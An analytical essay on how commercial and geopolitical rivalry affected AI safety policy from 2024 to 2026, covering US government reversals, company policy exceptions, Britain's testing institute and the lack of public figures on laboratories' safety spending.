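Attention to AI safety declined in 2024 and 2025 and partly recovered in 2026. The United States dropped its reporting rule, OpenAI dissolved a research team, and both leading companies qualified their promises. Then the government gained early access to some models, CAISI's proposed budget more than doubled, and OpenAI gave itself a faster way to stop. The recovery depends mostly on voluntary measures, so a new president or chief executive could undo it quickly.

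The strongest evidence that rivalry weakens AI safety comes from the companies' own policies. OpenAI and Anthropic both name competitors' behaviour as a reason they might do less on safety than they otherwise would. Firms have a motive to blame their rivals, but they had no need to write this exception into a formal policy unless they thought they might use it. These competitors are mostly American, so a treaty with China would not remove the pressure.

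Rivalry with China explains less of what the American government did. The change of party better explains the repeal of January 2025. Trump gave China as his reason for postponing the order in May 2026, but he had just heard from businessmen who stood to lose money from slower releases. The two explanations are hard to separate, because fear of losing to China made the businessmen's case persuasive. That fear cannot be the full explanation, since OpenAI faced the same Chinese competitors and supported the draft.

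Rivalry also cannot explain why Trump moved back towards oversight, since nothing suggests that he worried less about China in June 2026 than in January 2025. New evidence of danger explains it better. CIO Dive says the release of Mythos overturned the White House's calculations, and OpenAI's pauses followed incidents of its own. Rivalry and lobbying probably affected how far the recovery went, and they help explain why the government asked for 30 days instead of 90.

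Britain is a useful comparison because it has no company competing to build the most advanced models. It too dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name, but it kept funding a large staff of testers. This may have been easier because delaying an American or Chinese model does little harm to British companies. One case isn't enough to establish that, and British ministers also wanted good relations with Washington.

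### The missing figures

No leading laboratory publishes its safety spending in a form that outsiders can compare with another's, so Gan had to assume that companies give 5 percent of their computing to safety. Safety spending is also hard to separate from other spending. Training a model to refuse to help with a weapon is safety work, but the same methods make the model more obedient and easier to sell, so a company can count them as safety or as product development. Listed companies in the United States report total research spending but don't have to list safety separately, so even a laboratory that joins the stock market may not disclose what it spends on safety.

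Government records have similar gaps. The NSA's work is classified, so the public cannot tell how many models it has examined, for how long, or whether any company delayed a release as a result. Incident counts are no substitute, because a laboratory that tests its models more thoroughly will find more incidents.

Four figures from each company would show much of what has happened to AI safety under competition: the share of computing it uses for safety research, the number of people who do that research full time, the days between the end of training and release, and the number of releases it has delayed because of a test. The accord's outside auditors could check all four, but the accord does not require anyone to publish what the auditors find.
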